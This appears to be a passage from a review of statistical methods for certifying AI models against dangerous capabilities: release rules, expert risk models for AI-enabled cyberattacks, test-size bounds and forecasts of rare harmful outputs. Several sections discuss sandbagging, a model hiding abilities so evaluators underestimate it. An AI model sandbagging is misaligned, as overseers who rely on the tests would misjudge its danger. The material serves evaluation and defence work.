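Kaur derives a release rule from the costs of the two possible errors. Let L, the loss ratio, be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Let P be the probability, after testing, that the model is dangerous. Release has the lower expected loss, or an equal one, if

P × (cost of releasing a dangerous model) ≤ (1 − P) × (cost of an unnecessary delay),

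which means that the odds of danger, P/(1 − P), are at most 1/L. Testing multiplies the prior odds, O, by the strength of the evidence, which is the probability of the test result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. The certifier should therefore release the model only if the evidence multiplies the odds by

1 / (L × O) or less.

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and that the prior odds of danger are even. To justify release, the evidence must then cut those odds to 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. A 1% limit on the probability of danger is the same rule with a loss ratio of 99, so anyone who adopts such a limit implicitly judges how much worse a dangerous release is than an unnecessary delay.

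Kaur works out how many tests this would take if a dangerous model produced harmful output at a certain rate, an acceptable model did so half as often, and every test came back clean:

| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Clean tests required |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, enough only for the first row. Expected value is therefore not a lenient criterion when the potential harm is large and the prior odds are substantial. A more discriminating method needs far fewer tests. Each failure with the method in Kaur's earlier example cuts the odds to a ninth, so three independent failures are enough.

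The same rule can also permit release without any testing. If the certifier starts with a 0.5% probability of danger and the loss ratio is still 100, the odds are below the limit. The prior odds can matter as much as the tests, and Kaur's rule includes no method for setting them.

### From test scores to probabilities

Murray, Barrett and colleagues propose a procedure for estimating risk from capability scores. Modellers choose scenarios that each combine a type of attacker, target and attack. They break down the risk in each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They first estimate these figures for a world without AI, using past incidents where possible, and then estimate how AI changes them.

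In a hypothetical case, 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is 100 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. If AI raises attempts to eight per group and the success rate to 5%, the expected damage rises to $40 million a year, of which $30 million is due to AI.

The modellers divide the probability of success further, into the steps of the attack. If every step is necessary, they multiply the probabilities, each conditional on the success of the steps before it. If any of several independent routes would do, the probability that at least one succeeds is

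1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ).

The modellers use expert estimates to convert test scores into risk estimates. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and select about five. For each task, they ask experts what value a factor in the risk model would take if this were the hardest task the AI could reliably solve. For example, an expert might estimate the probability that a criminal group with access to such an AI would develop a certain kind of malware. The answers form a curve from capability to risk, which the modellers can reuse for later AI models. A score from a weak elicitation method would place an AI model too low on the curve, so every estimate read from that point would also be too low.

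Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. To combine the results, a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's stated uncertainty, and calculates the damage. The method gives the experts equal weight and preserves their disagreement about the total.

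The average of a pool of expert estimates can be far from the typical estimate. If eight experts expect $10 million of damage and a ninth expects $1 billion, the median is $10 million but the mean is $120 million. An expected-value reasoner who trusts all nine equally has to use the mean.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts estimated the figures for one kind, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, and each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round. Language models prompted to act as experts estimated the figures for the other eight. The results suggested that the AI available in late 2025 increased expected damage from seven of the nine kinds of attack. The researchers advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

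### Two applications from 2026

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated the danger from malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. They put the damage from two such worms in 2017 at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Both used exploits that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Developing exploits of that quality is much harder than the other steps in making a worm, so they mainly asked what would happen if AI enabled more people to develop them.

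Halstead and Righetti defined a capability level at which AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, develop such an exploit. They then asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records to estimate the risk if models with published weights and no safeguards reached this level. According to their risk model, expected damage from the first major worm attack would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Respondents who estimated the overall risk directly thought it would rise three- to fivefold. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and Halstead and Righetti treat the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

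Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model as capable at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in expected harm if the model did nothing to help defenders. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their other inputs, including the effects of restricting access, were their own illustrative assumptions.

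About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from common attacks such as phishing, where defenders also use AI. If AI-assisted defence prevented half of the harm from these attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. To bring the original total below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. The estimated harm added by public access stays above $1 billion a year throughout the interval for the cost of cybercrime. Whether restricted access would be safe enough depends much more on the assumptions.

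Anterola and colleagues applied the same approach to biological weapons and found too little evidence to set a numerical limit. Expected value can still guide a decision in such a domain, but the certifier would have to rely on rougher judgements.

### How good the estimates are

Nobody can check most of these estimates against real outcomes, because the attacks are hypothetical, but comparing different panels' estimates provides a partial check. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) compared two panels of human experts' estimates of the probability that attackers with AI of varying ability would successfully develop malware. The two panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. In the running example, a much smaller difference could reverse the decision.

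Lorenz and Fritz also tested panels of simulated experts, run on language models, on questions with known answers. The panels saw AI agents' scores on a cybersecurity benchmark and predicted the score of another agent that the researchers had left out. For the two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, predicted and actual scores had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they called plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

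Predicting a benchmark score from similar scores is easier than predicting how many criminals will use a new tool. In Murray, Quarks and colleagues' study, simulated and human experts gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increased total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

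Some errors come from how questions are worded. When Lorenz and Fritz asked about the size of ransom payments, most of the simulated experts gave an average across all attacks, including those in which the victim paid nothing. Rewording the question removed most of the discrepancy with the human answers.

Experts can also share a mistake. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, completed in January 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach the specified exploit level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. After Mythos Preview, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates appeared conservative. Larger panels, such as the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reduce the influence of individual errors but not shared ones.

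There is also disagreement about whether to divide the risk into parts at all. In the comments under *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one critic argued that experts who know a model well should estimate its annual damage directly, because they can then consider everything that matters. The research team replied that experts find narrow questions easier and interpret them more consistently. It accepted that errors in combining the answers might cancel out this advantage, and hoped to try both approaches. Halstead and Righetti used both, and the estimates of the risk were broadly similar in size.

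### Many attackers

As the running example has already shown, expected harm rises with the number of independent attackers. If there are n of them, the chance that at least one uses method D is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

The 100 units of harm again occur only once, however many attackers use D, so the expected harm in units equals the percentage chance that at least one of them does. The second column of the table shows the results. The third column drops the assumption that the certifier knows each attacker's chance is 10%. Instead, the certifier treats 20% and zero as equally likely. The average is still 10%, but whichever figure is correct applies to all the attackers.

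| Attackers | Known 10% chance each | Either 20% each or zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

With one attacker, the expected-value criterion justifies safeguards only if they cost less than 10. With ten independent attackers the limit rises to 65, and with 50 it rises to almost 100, which is the limit under the worst-case criterion. With 50 attackers, the two criteria therefore give the same result for nearly all safeguards, although the certifier still thinks that any particular attacker will probably not use D.

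In the third column, the expected harm can never exceed 50, however many attackers there are, because there is an even chance that none of them can use D. A certifier who puts uncertain estimates into the independent formula will therefore overstate the risk.

Attackers also influence one another. If they all follow the same online guide, either all of them use D or none do, and the chance that anyone uses D stays at 10% however many attackers there are. If ten attackers divided ten methods, including D, among themselves, one of them would be certain to use D. So when ten attackers each have a 10% chance of using D, the chance that at least one of them does can be anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on how their choices are related.

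The formula also treats the number of attackers as fixed. More people may attack when success becomes more likely, but Murray, Barrett and colleagues' procedure doesn't model this. Conversely, defenders who notice the first attack may block the method before anyone else can use it.

### Methods that nobody has invented

A common objection is that nobody can assign sound probabilities to elicitation methods that don't exist yet. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which is that traditional risk assessment assumes engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor but not for AI systems that people use for open-ended purposes.

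The certifier doesn't need a probability for each unknown method, however. In the running example with one attacker, let x be the chance that the attacker uses some method outside the set that reaches the threshold. If the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the expected harm is

10 × (1 − x) + 100 × x = 10 + 90x.

This exceeds the safeguards' cost of 15 once x is above about 5.6%. The certifier only has to judge whether x is above or below that threshold. Past score increases from later methods can inform this judgement.

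If the certifier can't say whether x is closer to 2% or 20%, the expected-value criterion still gives an answer, but the answer depends on which number the certifier chooses. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own procedure. It treats the test scores as accurate, so poor elicitation or sandbagging would lower the risk estimates in every scenario at once. They expect that if their risk model included a probability of such underperformance, that probability would matter more than any other input.

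### Attackers who respond to the decision

Fixed probabilities can also mislead because attackers respond to what the certifier does. Suppose method E scores 45%, but nobody uses it because D works better. A safeguard that costs 4 and blocks only D appears to reduce the expected harm from 10 to zero. If everyone who would have used D switches to E, the harm is still 10, and the certifier has spent 4 without reducing it.

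The remedy is to make the probabilities depend on the action. For each action a, the certifier calculates

Σ p(m | a) × loss(a, m),

where p(m | a) is the probability that the attacker uses method m after the certifier has chosen a. If the attacker always finds the most harmful method still available, the result again matches the worst case.

Predicting these responses is difficult. The critic of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* pointed out that attacks might multiply once they become profitable, while growing losses would lead companies to improve their defences. The research team agreed that its models did not capture these effects well. The team could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the results worse.

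### Rare and extreme losses

When a possible loss is very large, a tiny difference in its probability can determine the result. Suppose releasing the model in the running example also carries a remote risk of a disaster with a loss of 10 million units. At a probability of one in a million, this adds 10 units to the expected loss, as much as the whole risk from method D. At one in 100 million, it adds only 0.1. Surveying experts is not a reliable way to distinguish between those probabilities.

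In the published estimates, extreme values sometimes had a large effect on the average. In the human experts' estimates for ransomware, the average damage with AI was above the 75th percentile of the distribution. In two other scenarios, expected damage was lower when attackers had AI, partly because the simulated experts considered the tools unhelpful to those attackers, and partly because they often gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, which removed some of the very large losses from the average.

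Murray, Barrett and colleagues say that their procedure probably underestimates total risk where extreme losses matter, and they recommend modelling those losses separately. Doing so would make the guess about their probability more visible, but it wouldn't make it easier to get right. The worst-case criterion doesn't avoid the problem, because the certifier must still decide whether to include a possible disaster in the set of possibilities. Under the expected-value criterion, by contrast, halving the disaster's probability halves its influence.

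Rough estimates can also be useful before they are reliable. The first large probabilistic study of US reactor safety, published in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But it had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures that had worried regulators. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed in much the same way, from seemingly minor events.

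### Who chooses the probabilities

A developer's incentive to argue for convenient probabilities is a source of bias, and so is the structure of the risk model. The critic of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* warned that experts may agree on narrow questions while the organisers' method of combining the answers hides a much larger disagreement about the total risk.

Defenders of the expected-value criterion reply that explicit numbers are easier to challenge than phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Reviewers can see which estimate determines the result, replace it and repeat the calculation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues suggest publishing predictions of the results before running studies of how much AI helps attackers, then comparing the two. This would give forecasters a reason to be accurate, although few such studies would measure the rare disasters that matter most.

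Convenient estimates are also harder to defend when there are several attackers. With ten independent attackers and safeguards that cost 15, a developer would have to argue that each attacker has less than about a 1.6% chance of using D, compared with less than 15% for a single attacker.

Another precaution is to keep disputed estimates out of the rule. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger cyber safeguards once a model completes AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" at a non-zero rate, in a fixed testing setup with a budget of 100 million tokens. The harm estimates help explain why that capability matters, but a developer could not avoid the safeguards by disputing the $67.9 billion estimate.

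## Inferring capability beyond the methods tested

Anterola and colleagues' proposed rule applies once a model completes "The Last Ones" at a non-zero rate. Whether an evaluator sees any successes depends partly on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Under any criterion, a certifier has to infer the model's true success rates from a limited number of runs, and use results from the methods the evaluator tried to judge how the model would perform with methods that attackers may use later.

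### Luck and the highest score

Suppose an evaluator makes 50 attempts with each of ten elicitation methods, and every method has a true success rate of 30%. Chance alone will make some of the ten scores higher than others. The standard deviation of one score is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points.

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected highest score is about

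30 + 1.54 × 6.5 ≈ 40%.

The highest score therefore overstates every method's true rate by about ten points. If the capability threshold were 40%, this model would reach it about 59% of the time.

The bias grows with the number of methods and shrinks with the number of attempts per method. The expected highest score is about 47% with 100 methods, and about 33% with ten methods and 500 attempts each. The bias is also small when one method is far better than the rest, because luck then rarely decides which method scores highest.

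The remedy is to choose the method on one set of tasks and score it on another. The winning method's lucky successes don't carry over to new tasks, so its expected score falls back to 30%. METR's 2024 guidelines had evaluators improve the agent on development tasks and take its score from a separate test set. A much higher score on the development tasks was a sign that the evaluators might have overfitted the agent to those tasks. Rerunning the original tasks would remove luck between runs but would not expose this overfitting.

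The new score is an unbiased estimate for the chosen method, which may not be the best one. If the evaluator, by chance, chose a method with a true rate of 30% over one with 35%, the retest will still be near 30%. Retesting the top two or three methods reduces this risk, although taking the highest of the retests brings back a little of the original bias.

Insensitive tests bias the highest result downwards. In an early theoretical model, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, ranked tests by the level of danger they detect and took the highest level detected as the estimate. The model has no false alarms, so the estimate can never be too high. If the tests have the same sensitivity r at every level, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than d levels is

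e^(−r × d).

When r is 0.5, the estimate falls more than two levels short 37% of the time. When a model has passed a threshold by one level, the tests detect this only 39% of the time.

### What a clean result bounds

If a method's true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

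For 520 trials, the bound is about 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur uses 520 trials because AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a rate above the bound would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on how plausible higher rates were before the test. The bound may be too loose to be reassuring, since at a rate of 0.57%, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

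The bound applies only to the method and the kinds of task in the test. If the evaluator used plain prompts, the bound sets no limit on what fine-tuning would achieve. A model could also be harmless on almost every kind of request in the test but dangerous on a kind that the test omits. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent attacks. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) find that the number of tests needed for one guarantee to cover several environments depends on how much the environments differ.

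The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to respond to these in the same way. If prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the variance is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times that for independent prompts. The 520 prompts are then about as informative as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

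Evaluators also have to say whether they are counting prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal, with five responses sampled per prompt. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The published figures are not enough to calculate the share of such responses, which matters because users receive individual responses.

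### How much a failed search should lower the probability of danger

Kaur's formula, described earlier, gives the probability that the model is dangerous, which a bound on a success rate does not. It multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀) after each independent failure, where q₁ and q₀ are the method's success rates on dangerous and acceptable models. Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest change in the odds that one result could produce within a given testing budget. The table shows the probability of danger after no successes, given even starting odds, for some of Kaur's illustrative rates.

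| Test | Success rate if dangerous | Success rate if acceptable | Probability of danger after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% |
| 520 prompts | 1% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 1 search | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 searches | 90% | 85% | 12% |
| 5 searches | 90% | 10% | 0.002% |

Both searches succeed on 90% of dangerous models, but five failures of the undiscriminating search are slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the discriminating search.

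A search here means a tester's whole campaign, and each search counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous reply, has completed one trial. An independent second trial would have to start fresh, with a different tester or random seed and no shared notes. Counting each prompt as a trial would make the evidence of safety look far stronger than it is.

Kaur's calculation also shows when a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. If dangerous models answer harmfully once in 100 prompts and acceptable ones half as often, a dangerous model should produce about five harmful answers in 520 prompts. Getting exactly one would therefore favour the hypothesis that the model is acceptable, and getting none would favour it more. With 520 prompts and acceptable models still harmful half as often, the two results are equally strong evidence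 when dangerous models answer harmfully about 0.13% of the time. At lower rates, a single harmful answer is the stronger evidence. These comparisons concern how often a model causes harm rather than whether it is capable of causing it.

To estimate q₁, the evaluator needs a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Developers often build suitable models, but Kaur finds that almost none report how often their methods succeed on them. A few control runs leave q₁ very uncertain. If a method finds the known ability in ten runs out of ten, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is only 74%. At that rate, and with q₀ at 10%, one failure on the target model would lower the probability of danger from 50% to about 22%, compared with 10% if the detection rate were 90%.

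The rate on acceptable models is harder to measure, because the evaluator needs models known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀ when no estimate is available, since this understates the strength of the evidence.

Sandbagging causes a more serious error, because a detection rate measured on a positive control that performs honestly is too high for a model that hides its abilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would hide the ability from every search. Two failures of the discriminating search then reduce the odds of danger to about 13% of their original value, not the 1.2% that the formula gives, and more failures do not reduce them further.

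### Tests for absence

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) treat a claim of absence as a one-sided statistical test. The evaluator assumes that the model's success rate is at or above a threshold, and rejects that assumption only if the results would be improbable if it were true. With a threshold of 1% and the usual 5% significance level, 299 trials with no successes are enough to reject it. With one success, the evaluator needs 473 trials.

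A small test can also reject acceptable models. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials and so failing a test that allows no successes. With 473 trials and one success allowed, it would fail only 8% of the time. If its true rate were 0.5%, still below the threshold, it would fail the 299-trial test 78% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were too small for the thresholds that their policy claims implied.

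They also propose a sequential test. After each trial, the evaluator compares how well the results so far fit a dangerous rate and an acceptable one, and stops once one fits much better than the other. When the capability is truly absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. The calculation has to account for the stopping rule, because an evaluator who adds runs until an ordinary confidence interval falls below the threshold is more likely to get that result by chance. Under METR's 2024 protocol, evaluators could repeat the tasks in this way and were therefore asked to correct for early stopping.

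### Many capabilities at once

The chance of error also increases when an evaluator tests for many capabilities. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold for 20 independent capabilities. If each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive divides the significance level by the number of capabilities, here to 0.25%. At a threshold of 1%, the evaluator needs 597 trials without a success for each capability instead of 299. They also derive a Simes correction, which is less strict because it ranks the results by strength and applies a less strict level to the weaker ones.

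Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend the opposite for studies of uplift, the extra ability people gain from using a model. They warn that corrections such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks", and ask researchers to report results both with and without them. They also want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety, such as a fivefold improvement.

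The two recommendations differ because the studies begin from different default hypotheses:

| | Test for absence | Uplift study |
|---|---|---|
| Default hypothesis | The capability is at or above the threshold | The model gives no uplift |
| A significant result means | The capability is below the threshold | The model gives uplift |
| A strict correction makes it harder to | Declare the model safe | Report a danger |
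| Error that becomes more likely | False alarm | Missed danger |

In a one-sided test, a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons raises an uplift study's chance of missing a real effect from 5% to about 31%. In a test for absence, the same correction protects the public by making a false finding of absence less likely, but it also makes it harder for the developer to establish that there is no meaningful uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that a researcher who finds no significant uplift should not report safety on that basis, but should run an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any effect is within a range set in advance.

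A correction is also unnecessary for some decisions. Suppose the certifier will release the model only if it passes all 20 tests for absence. If one capability is at or above its threshold, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so the chance of a wrong release is also at most 5%. The correction is needed when the evaluator publishes a separate claim of absence for each capability. A certifier who minimises expected loss doesn't need a default hypothesis, because the loss ratio already measures how much worse one error is than the other.

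### Safety margins

These calculations cover only methods the evaluator has tried. The simplest way to allow for untried methods is to add a safety margin. METR's 2024 protocol had developers adjust the measured score for what further elicitation or scaling might add, then compare the adjusted score with the threshold. It also asked evaluators to declare that they thought the margin was sufficient. METR suggested checking these declarations later by having another team try to raise the score and by comparing the projected performance with what the model eventually achieved.

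The right size for the margin is hard to judge from a single experiment. A margin based on METR's work on GPT-4 agents would be about eight percentage points, but AISI later lengthened the cyber time horizon of leading models sevenfold by raising the token budget alone. If the threshold is 10 hours and a model's measured horizon is 2 hours, the model would pass with a threefold margin (6 hours) but fail with a sevenfold one (14 hours).

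A record of past elicitation gaps would give the margin a firmer basis. Suppose evaluators know how much later methods raised the scores of 19 earlier models. If the new model's gap is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, there is a 5% chance that it is the largest, in which case a margin equal to the largest gap on record would be too small.

A certifier who minimises expected loss can use the whole record. If the model's score is 15 points below the threshold and two of the 19 earlier gaps were larger than that, better elicitation has a 10% to 15% chance of taking the model past the threshold. Neither calculation assumes a particular distribution of gaps, but both assume that the new model resembles the old ones.

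Developers have given little public justification for their margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one framework at 25% for how it accounts for later improvements. In that framework, the developer mentioned a "safety buffer" and said it might test more often or change its alert threshold if progress made the buffer inadequate. The reviewers wanted to know which improvements the developer had considered and how it had forecast them. They added that reasoning models can often gain more from extra computing after training, which makes margins based on older models less reliable.

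### Forecasting from elicitation effort

Instead of adding a margin, evaluators can try harder to elicit capabilities, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that some further improvement will always be possible. It considers a policy of exceeding the effort of any likely attacker, and judges this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort.

METR proposed in 2024 that evaluators instead measure how scores rise with elicitation effort and fit a scaling law. Suppose a model scores 20% after one week of elicitation, 25% after two weeks and 30% after four. If every doubling of effort adds five points, the score after w weeks is

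20 + 5 × log₂(w).

The forecast reaches a 40% threshold at 16 weeks of work and 45% at 32 weeks. A certifier who expects attackers to do the equivalent of 32 weeks' work should treat the model as above the threshold, even though it has not exceeded the threshold in any test. AISI's results on token budgets roughly followed this pattern.

The forecast assumes that the fitted curve keeps its shape and that a week of an attacker's work is as productive as a week of the evaluator's. Elicitation effort is harder to count than tokens because it includes ideas as well as hours. The curve describes the gain from more of the same kind of work.

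Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested a related forecast on thousands of models that many teams had fine-tuned or otherwise trained further. For each amount of compute used in the original training, they estimated the 98th percentile of the models' scores instead of the maximum, because outliers were common. They then checked whether models from the following months stayed within the estimated limit.

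On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Later models exceeded the limit more often than forecast in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following instructions. Further training had also improved the original models most in these two areas. On knowledge tests, the original models were already close to the limit.

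This is encouraging for forecasts of what other teams will achieve with familiar techniques. But each check covered only the next three months and didn't extend to higher levels of compute, and none of the benchmarks measured a dangerous capability. Zhang, Jin and colleagues note that a new kind of training recipe could raise the limit without any increase in the original compute.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

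An attacker may need only one success in many attempts, so evaluators also extrapolate from a few attempts to a large number. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Putting the measured rate into this formula gives too low an answer on average. After one success in ten attempts, it gives a 41% chance of success in five. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses an unbiased estimator,

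1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where c is the number of successes in n attempts and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. This gives 50%, because half of all possible groups of five attempts include the successful one. The estimator works only when k is no larger than n. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method for much larger values of k and checks it against 10,000 samples per problem, where it was consistently more accurate than earlier methods.

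Sampling a model's answers repeatedly can change the results a great deal. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small open models without trying to bypass their safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. With 10,000 samples per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

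To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so that the average estimated how often the original model gave harmful answers. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But rewording a request without changing its meaning sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is weak evidence about the rate for another.

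Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the most dangerous request in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They first estimate the probability p that each test request produces the behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for the highest scores the logarithm of the share of requests above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The score that one request in n will exceed is then

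−(log n + b) / a, where a is negative.

In an invented example, the two upper rows come from a test and the two lower rows are forecasts:

| Rarity of the request | Score ψ | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

A test of 1,000 requests would probably produce no harmful answers here, but in a deployment of 100,000 requests, the worst request would elicit a harmful answer about one time in five.

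Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 requests, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of every harmful answer would have taken much more computation.

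Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later got less favourable results when they applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They point out that the method assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of request that will be most dangerous in use. In one of their experiments, the most effective attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

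To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which reduced the squared error about sixtyfold in that experiment. The method is a tool for developers, though, and Schwarzer and Niekum caution that training on a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

More direct methods also depend on the test distribution. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for severe behaviour in stages and multiply the stages' probabilities. If three stages each keep the worst tenth of prompts, and a fifth of the final sample meets the definition of severe, the overall probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%. An ordinary search for attacks would also find severe cases, but would not show how common they are. Eshra and colleagues studied excessively long and repetitive answers, not dangerous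 capabilities. Their estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and they advise against reading the estimates as rates for real use.

A certifier could try to apply extreme-value forecasting to elicitation methods by treating the scores of tested methods as a sample and forecasting the best score among a larger number of methods. This would require future methods to be random draws from the same population as the tested ones, but attackers choose methods because they work, and researchers design new ones to overcome the failures of the old. Even for individual requests, Jones and colleagues didn't test their forecasts on attackers who adapt to the model.

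### Sudden improvements and sandbagging

A new kind of method can make any of these forecasts fail. In the example with weekly effort, the evaluator expects 45% after 32 weeks. If someone then publishes a scaffold that helps this model as much as Project Naptime helped GPT-4 Turbo, the model may pass the threshold in a day. The evaluator could not have predicted this from the earlier scores, which would have fitted the line perfectly. A margin based on past gaps allows for such jumps only if the record contains similar ones, and an extreme-value forecast allows for them only if the test includes the new kind of attack.

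Sandbagging can leave the trend line just as smooth. Suppose the model's true scores after one, two and four weeks are 40%, 50% and 60%, but it gives wrong answers to half the tasks it could solve. The evaluator sees 20%, 25% and 30%, and forecasts 45% after 32 weeks, although the true trend leads to 90%. Past gaps for honest models don't show how large the margin should be, because this gap has a different cause. Positive controls and training on correct answers to the test address the problem more directly than any extrapolation from the scores.

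Evaluators can at least count how often jumps have happened. In the running example, safeguards costing 15 units are worthwhile if the chance that the attacker will use an unknown method above the threshold exceeds about 5.6%. Suppose that no such method appeared for 20 comparable earlier models, and that the attacker would certainly use one if it existed. The 95% upper bound on the chance of a jump is then 14%, so a certifier who plans for that bound would add the safeguards.

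A certifier who minimises expected loss would use a best estimate instead. If every possible jump rate seemed equally likely beforehand, that estimate is 1 in 22, or 4.5%, and the safeguards are not worth using. The upper bound would fall below 5.6% only after 53 models had shown no jump.

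## Criteria between the worst case and the expected value

Two certifiers can decide differently on the same evidence if one plans for an upper bound and the other uses a best estimate. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that fall between the worst-case and expected-value criteria. Some use no probabilities, and others use a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

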